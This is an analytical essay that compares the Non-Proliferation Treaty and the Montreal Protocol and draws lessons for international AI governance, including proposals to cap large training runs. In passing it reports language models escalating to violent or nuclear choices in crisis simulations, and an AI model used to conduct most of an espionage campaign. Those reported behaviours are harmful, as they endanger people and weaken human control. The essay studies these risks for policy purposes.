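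Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes it as a sign of strain. Conferences are a poor measure of the treaty's health, though, because members have agreed on a final document at only four of the eleven, and its obligations stay in force either way. There had never been three failures in a row before, and the next conference is not until 2031.

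Iran itself is a much bigger problem. Before the strikes of June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran can now say where it all is. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but have seen no other site since, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency reported in November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

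Iran has not left the treaty. Its foreign minister says it remains committed and is discussing its nuclear doctrine but has not decided to change it, according to Metbuat.az's *İranın nüvə doktrinasında dəyişiklik edilməyib*. Kommersant reports that Iran's parliament is ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly if the leadership wants one. If Kaplow is right that violations encourage more violations, an Iranian bomb would weaken the treaty well beyond Iran. The bombing of inspected sites may also weaken it, because governments now have to wonder whether admitting inspectors will help protect their plants or help others target them.

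Progress on the treaty's other aim, disarmament, has also reversed. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, far fewer than in the 1980s. But about 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, some 130 more than a year earlier.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987,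 before scientists had established that CFCs were responsible for the Antarctic hole.

The first version was modest, and its members have tightened it several times since.

| Decision | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFCs by mid-1998 and freeze halons, which are used in fire extinguishers | Ten years' grace |
| London, 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000 | End both by 2010 |
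| Copenhagen, 1992 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996 | No change |
| Montreal, 2007 | End nearly all HCFCs, the first substitutes, by 2020 | End nearly all by 2030 |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cut HFCs, the next substitutes, by 85% by 2036 | Cut by 80–85% by the mid-2040s |

Trade rules made staying out costly. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993, and also banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each time a country joined, those still outside lost another supplier and another customer. Non-members therefore could not profit by taking over the business that members gave up.

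Poorer countries also objected that rich ones had caused the damage. China and India held out until the London meeting created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion, and every country has joined the protocol.

Countries have phased out nearly 99% of controlled ozone-depleting substances, by the United Nations' count. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 forecast that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

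### The illegal CFC-11

The protocol has also survived a serious case of cheating. CFC-11, used mainly to make foam, should have been declining steadily in the air, since reported production had been close to zero for years. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Annual emissions had apparently risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily explain such a large rise, so somebody was probably making the chemical again.

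Campaigners at the Environmental Investigation Agency then contacted foam manufacturers in China, and 18 companies said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 researchers used wind models and air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, mostly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government disputed the scale of the problem but raided factories and tightened its monitoring. By 2019 annual global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes below their recent average and back near their 2008–2012 level.

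Nobody has fully accounted for the rest of the rise, and the official reporting system had missed all of it. The protocol has no international inspectorate for chemical plants, so discovery depended on scientists who were measuring the air for their own purposes. They were also lucky to have monitoring stations downwind of the factories. Otherwise, they would have known that somebody was cheating but would have struggled to say who.

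### Whether ozone was an easy problem

Sceptics argue that the Montreal Protocol could hardly have failed. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. A company that expected to lead the market in substitutes, which it could sell for more, had good reason to welcome a ban on CFCs. The US government also had reason to act even if other countries did not. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an official American estimate that unilateral cuts in CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer.

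The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler studied the cuts in CFC emissions that 61 countries made in the late 1980s and found a pattern consistent with each country pursuing its own interest. They argued that the first version of the Montreal Protocol was largely symbolic because it required cuts that governments were going to make anyway.

The claim about substitutes is wrong about the order of events. DuPont began looking for alternatives in the 1970s, when regulation seemed likely, and stopped around 1980, when it no longer did. In 1986 it said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there were a market for them. It promised to stop making CFCs only in March 1988, six months after governments had signed the protocol. Chemists already knew of HFC-134a, which later replaced CFCs in refrigerators. But nobody was making it on a commercial scale, its safety tests were incomplete,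 and the lubricants in existing compressors did not work with it.

The economist Eugénie Dugoua has tested this more systematically by comparing counts of patents and scientific articles that mentioned possible CFC substitutes with counts of those that mentioned other industrial molecules. After the protocol, research on the substitutes rose sharply relative to research on the other molecules. Manufacturers would not spend heavily to replace a cheap product that worked until they knew governments would ban it.

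Some alternatives to CFCs were available sooner than industry had expected. Electronics firms had called one CFC solvent essential for cleaning circuit boards, but within a few years they were using water, a solvent made from citrus peel, or no cleaning at all. This helps the sceptics a little, since the change turned out to be easy, though nobody had tried to find that out before the protocol.

Murdoch and Sandler's argument explains the first cuts better than the later ones. Rich countries might well have halved their CFC use without a treaty. China and India had little reason to stop then, since their consumption was low and growing, and without the protocol's trade rules and fund they could have become the world's main producers. NASA researchers modelled a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. Comparing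 the protocol with that world overstates what it achieved, because governments would surely have reacted long before then. Still, the protocol very probably made the phase-out faster and more complete.

The Montreal Protocol has had small drawbacks. Asthma patients in the United States had to switch to more expensive inhalers, and smugglers profitably moved CFCs through Miami in the 1990s. The HFCs that replaced many CFCs do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so the members agreed in 2016 to cut them too. CFCs warm the climate even more, so the protocol has still slowed global warming overall.

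### The verdicts

| Test | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| It met its aim | Mostly for stopping the spread of weapons, no for disarmament | Yes, though full recovery is decades away |
| Governance caused the result | Partly, and the treaty's own share is uncertain | Very probably, less clearly for the first cuts |
| The actors that matter complied | Mostly. Three nuclear-armed states never joined, North Korea left, and several members cheated | Yes, apart from illegal production that has largely stopped |
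| It lasted | Yes, 56 years so far, but Iran may leave | Yes, 37 years so far, with stricter rules |
| Its costs were acceptable | Disputed, because enforcement has included sanctions and war | Yes |

The Montreal Protocol is a clear success by this standard. The NPT falls short of a clear success, but it has probably done more good than most treaties that meet the standard more easily, because each country that remains without nuclear weapons removes one way for a nuclear war to start.

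### A chemical and a weapon

The protocol controlled a technology that no country needed for its defence, with one small exception. Armed forces used halons to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, where the crew could die if an extinguisher worked more slowly. The protocol ended production of new halons in richer countries in 1994, but it allowed for this military use by letting armies keep and recycle what they had, and the US military built up a reserve.

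A country that cut CFCs alone was still better off, and a neighbour that cheated could make cheaper foam but gained no military advantage. With nuclear weapons, a country that disarms alone may be vulnerable to threats from one that does not. Better treaty drafting cannot remove this difference in what countries stand to lose.

Violations were also easier to detect than they would be for nuclear weapons. Researchers found the illegal CFC-11 without entering China, so they could prove the violation without exposing military secrets. The cheating went on for about five years before anyone reported it, but it has probably delayed ozone recovery only slightly, because ozone recovers once emissions stop. A five-year delay would be too long to stop a bomb program as fast as the Soviet Union's, which took only four years from Stalin's order to its first bomb.

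Some of the Montreal Protocol's methods have counterparts in nuclear policy. Its trade rules resemble nuclear export controls, since both reward membership with market access. Its fund for CFC substitutes resembles the offer of civilian nuclear help, but help with reactors and fuel can bring a country closer to a bomb, while paying for substitutes does not bring anyone closer to making CFCs.

Nuclear non-proliferation most resembles the CFC phase-out in its use of substitutes. Governments want the bomb mainly for safety, and an American guarantee gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea much of that safety without one. In effect, the United States supplied and paid for a substitute for the bomb, as governments later paid for substitutes for CFCs. This suggests that lessons from an industrial chemical can apply to military technology, at least where the aim is to stop it from spreading. But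 the guarantee works only because the United States has nuclear weapons, so the same promise that gives allies a reason to forgo the bomb also gives the United States a reason to keep it. That may be part of why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has done so much better at non-proliferation than at disarmament.

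## What the record implies for governing AI

Writers on AI governance draw their historical comparisons mostly from nuclear technology, especially when they worry about war or catastrophe. Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that make this comparison in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Some study the years around 1945, and others study deterrence, international bodies such as the IAEA, or the safety rules for nuclear power stations. Hatz finds that the history is a source of concepts and of lessons about approaches that failed, and that it makes radical proposals easier to discuss. She argues that it can be useful in these ways even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear technology.

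That is fair for concepts and proposals, though a precedent for proposing something is no evidence that it would work. Warnings require a closer resemblance between the past case and AI than Hatz allows. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom she cites, think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have preserved the American lead, and they expect rivals to reject an AI plan that does the same. Their prediction follows only if the country proposing the rules is again ahead and wants to stay ahead, as is the case now. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States led China by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

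The philosopher Toby Ord, also in Hatz's review, doubts that a leading AI developer could keep its rivals far enough behind to leave its safety research until the end, since spies got into the wartime bomb project despite its extreme security. This is one of the safer inferences from the period, because it depends on how well organisations keep secrets and hardly at all on physics.

### Seven differences from the bomb

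Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history of the Baruch Plan with AI in mind, and in 2021 they listed the ways nuclear technology is a poor guide to AI. Most of these differences still hold in December 2026, but the points about openness and visible danger have weakened.

- Private developers. Governments paid for and controlled early nuclear work, while companies do most AI development. They still do, but the American government now intervenes more. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to treat its newest models as export-controlled. Anthropic temporarily withdrew them from public release.
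- Openness. AI research in 2021 was international and largely public. The leading companies now hold more back, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave a model with unusual hacking ability only to selected defenders. But DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had published a strong model in January 2025 that anyone could download.
- Economic value. Nobody knew in the 1940s what atomic energy would be worth. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, so this difference has grown.
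- Visible danger. Zaidi and Dafoe thought the risks of AI accidents could seem subtle or fantastic next to those of a bomb. There is more to point to now. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to carry out 80–90% of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. But there has been nothing like Hiroshima.
- Safety. Bombs and reactors do not learn or adapt, so their accidents are easier to manage. The UN's scientific panel on AI found in July 2026 that people still lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems.
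- Verification. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test or photograph a missile silo. They cannot tell from a photograph what a computer is calculating.
- Strategic value. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, further warheads add little. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which better AI would stop being worth having, and none has appeared since.

The lack of a plateau is particularly bad for treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept a cap on missiles partly because a few extra missiles would not have changed much. If a slightly better AI system can bring a large advantage, even a small breach of a cap on AI could matter a lot.

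Hendrycks and colleagues, in another work that Hatz reviews, suggest that rival countries could deter each other from bidding for dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". The threat might deter a visible attempt, but it would also give each government a strong reason to hide its data centres, as Iraq hid its nuclear programme better after Israel bombed its reactor. Hidden data centres would make any later agreement harder to check.

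Some differences from 1946 favour the governance of AI. Zaidi and Dafoe think that today's great powers know more about each other than the Americans and Soviets did then, and that their interests are less sharply opposed. Dodge and Hochberg disagree about the interests because they consider American and Chinese aims for the world order fundamentally at odds.

### Other technologies as models

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and matches models of governance to kinds of AI. A broad international structure like the nuclear one might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that outsiders can monitor. Much lighter rules, like those for the internet, could suit AI that poses little risk. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he suggests looking to genetic engineering and warns against copying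 how governments handled encryption.

This is more useful than asking whether AI is like the bomb, but one AI system can move between his categories overnight. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of hardware. The result is a file of numbers, called weights, which, unlike a bomb, can be copied any number of times. If the developer publishes the file or a thief takes it, other people can run the model on far less hardware than it took to train. Governments might therefore need something like nuclear controls while a company trains a model, and something more like laboratory rules once other people have it.

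Laboratory rules may not transfer well to AI either. AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in 2017, modeled on the biologists' meeting of 1975. Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that it produced principles but no concrete measures to contain risk. They think professional pressure works when experts agree on the aim and neither profit nor national security creates a strong incentive against it. In 1975 the biologists had a funding agency ready to turn their proposals into rules, and no government expected recombinant DNA to decide a war.

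### Competing proposals

Dodge and Hochberg oppose any AI treaty, applying Gray's argument about rivals with opposed aims. In their view, China wants AI agreements because American law would enforce the rules in the United States while the Communist Party ignored them in China, and because a country that is behind gains when everyone slows down. They also think AI is ill-suited to limits because the same model can help with a legal brief and a phishing attack on the same day, and an inspector would find nothing changed. They want the United States to deny China and its partners chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and cite estimates that this leverage will last five to ten years.

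The argument about inspectors is strong against a treaty on how people use AI but weaker against a limit on hardware, because export controls also depend on knowing where the chips are. Dodge and Hochberg show that those controls have been leaky. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them from China, the same tracking could help verify a treaty.

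Dodge and Hochberg could reply that a leak does less harm under export controls, because the controls do not require the United States to slow its own work. That is a good reason for Washington to demand better verification before it signs anything, but it does not justify their claim that the chance of a treaty limiting autocracies' most advanced work is "essentially zero". They say China would join only for its own advantage, but the same is true of most governments and most treaties. The Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and let American inspectors watch one of its factories once its leaders thought they would gain.

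Emery‑Xu and colleagues regard non-proliferation as the only form of multilateral governance with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies. Under their version, NPT+, a few leading countries would keep the most advanced AI, agree on norms for using it, and restrict the inputs that others need to build it. In return, other countries would get many of the benefits, for example by using the models over the internet without holding the weights. The leading countries would not have to inspect one another closely or give up their advanced AI.

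That last feature makes the plan realistic but also limits what it can do. The plan should appeal to someone who fears that a terrorist group will get hold of a dangerous model, but it offers only norms of use to someone who fears a reckless race between American and Chinese companies. The nuclear precedent also worked partly because American protection gave allies a substitute for the bomb. Access to a model is a weaker substitute if its supplier can switch it off, and governments that depend on American AI saw in June how quickly the Commerce Department could take models away with a letter.

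Wan and colleagues want a coalition of willing states to write a treaty on autonomous weapons without waiting for the great powers, as another coalition did for cluster munitions. They point to a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 that killed 168 people, according to Iranian authorities. An American AI targeting system probably relied on old data that marked the school as a military site. Old data could have misled human planners too, but they might have had more time to check it. A coalition treaty could stigmatize such weapons, but it would do little about the most advanced AI models, because almost all of them come from companies in two countries that would probably stay out.

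In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) favour arms control but concede that now may not be the time for it. They describe an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. They want AI researchers to develop ways to check whether countries are complying with an agreement. They want governments to start with confidence-building measures, which means telling each other more about their military AI without agreeing to limit it. These steps are modest, but the INF Treaty also needed engineers to start work before politicians had a deal.

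Binding limits on development are the strictest option. A new agency might monitor the supply of chips, or every training run above a certain size. Many writers in Hatz's review doubt that an "IAEA for AI" could work, because software changes quickly and is harder to monitor than uranium, companies own most of it, and governments disagree about the risks. Emery‑Xu and colleagues add that great powers have never accepted inspections as invasive as the IAEA's. That is too sweeping, since both superpowers accepted inspectors under the INF Treaty and the chemical weapons ban, although those inspectors were checking weapons that both sides had already decided to give up.

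### A limit on large training runs

The conditions that researchers have drawn from arms control are easier to apply to a specific proposal, such as a treaty that bans anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations unless they have an international licence. This figure and the ones that follow are only illustrations.

Such a run would be hard to hide at first. The number of chips it needs is the total number of calculations divided by what one chip can do in the time available:

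chips = total calculations ÷ (calculations per chip per second × seconds)

If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the developer needs about 290,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Satellites could detect a site like that, and its suppliers would know about it.

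A patient cheat could make the run much less conspicuous by spreading it over 1,000 days, which would require only 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts. Better methods would also reduce the number of chips needed, without any cheating. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, after three years 36,000 chips could do in 100 days what had taken 290,000. To keep restricting the same abilities, governments would have to lower the limit repeatedly, until it covered many ordinary data centres.

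Developers can also train a model on the output of a stronger one, so a small training run can produce a better model than its size suggests. DeepSeek reportedly trained its 2025 model for under $6 million, and Dodge and Hochberg think the model almost certainly learned from the output of Western models. But this method depends on stronger models already existing, so a limit that held back the leading developers would also hold back their imitators.

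After finding a data centre, inspectors would still need information about the work done there, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Full access could show them a company's training methods, its customers' data and perhaps the model's weights. If the armed forces used the same site, inspectors might also learn about military systems. Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out that a cyber weapon loses most of its value once a rival knows about it, whereas shells are just as useful after inspectors count them. AI also has many uses, and outsiders can hardly tell the military ones from the civilian ones. In this it resembles satellites and cyber weapons, which almost no treaty limits.

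Narrower inspections might be enough. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could tell missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off, and Fujimoto and Benz complain that no equivalent measurement shows whether an AI system will do harm. A training limit avoids that problem, because inspectors only have to know how much computing a training run used. Ideally, a device on the chips or in the building would report that number and nothing else. Mauricio Baker, whose study Hatz reviews, thinks hardware-based checks could make the problem no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled, if people develop the methods in advance. Emery‑Xu and colleagues suspect that some of the difficulties have no technical solution. The disagreement is partly about unfinished engineering, so neither side can be very confident.

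Inspectors would also have to work quickly. Scientists took about five years to report the illegal CFC-11, which was soon enough to protect the ozone layer, but the training run in this example takes only 100 days. Afterwards the weights could fit on ordinary storage, and a government that promised to delete them could not prove that it had kept no copy.

The best thing about the proposal is that it would need few countries. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so a treaty between the two could cover 90% of it. Both governments would have to count computing power that their companies rent abroad, and a lower limit would bring in more countries. For now, though, so few countries are involved that the problem looks more like limiting long-range missiles than banning landmines.

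The biggest drawback of a limit on large AI models is what the two governments would give up. The Washington Naval Treaty also covered a few countries and some very large, slow projects, but battleships only cost money, whereas large AI models earn it and may help with medicine and science as well as war. Governments could keep using existing models, which might partly replace the ones they gave up. The leader would still have to trust that the limit would not let its rival catch up, and the rival would have to trust that it would not make the leader's advantage permanent.

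If both governments seriously believed that a very large training run might produce a system nobody could control, they would sacrifice much less by accepting a limit, and weaker inspections might be enough. A government that secretly built atomic bombs could expect to be safer or stronger, because the bombs threatened mainly the other side, but an uncontrollable AI system would also endanger the government that built it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, says that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its abilities grow. If leaders think the danger is remote, or that their own engineers will manage it, they are in much the same position as the governments of 1946.

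### Agreements by December 2026

Governments have agreed to study and discuss AI much more than to limit it. The UN scientific panel on AI has 40 members and published its preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Its first full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The panel warns that solid evidence may arrive too late to use, a version of Collingridge's dilemma, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports. More than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines already exist, but people rarely test whether they work, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026).

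Binding law on civilian AI exists mainly within countries and in the European Union. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it excludes national defence and does not require members to apply it to national security.

The United States and China have moved from almost no official contact on AI to regular talks. In May 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they named it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). During the September visit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

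Trump sounded less sure two months later, after he and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither government has published what the guardrails are or when they will negotiate them. Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

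Trump and Xi also reached an understanding on military AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first says that humans should be involved in "any" military decision the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second promise is much weaker, because an officer could approve a campaign and then leave software to choose every target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has said how the understanding would work.

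The understanding goes further than the 2024 one, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the 2024 understanding was not a formal agreement either. Both promises were easy to make, since few leaders would want to let a machine make such a serious decision.

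Talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the laser ban, have not yet produced any rules. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. On 21 November the convention's members gave a group of government experts two years to draft one and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

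About 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and a single objection can block any decision, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Negotiators reached an agreement on blinding lasers under the same constraint, but armies had little interest in those lasers, whereas they are already using weapons with some autonomy in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

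Export controls, which China never agreed to, restrict its AI developers more than any of these agreements. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. American policy is therefore closer to what Dodge and Hochberg recommend than to any of the treaty proposals. That policy may make a training limit harder to verify later. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expect more curbs to push their companies towards self-sufficiency. If China made its own chips, foreign suppliers would have fewer records of where its computing power is.
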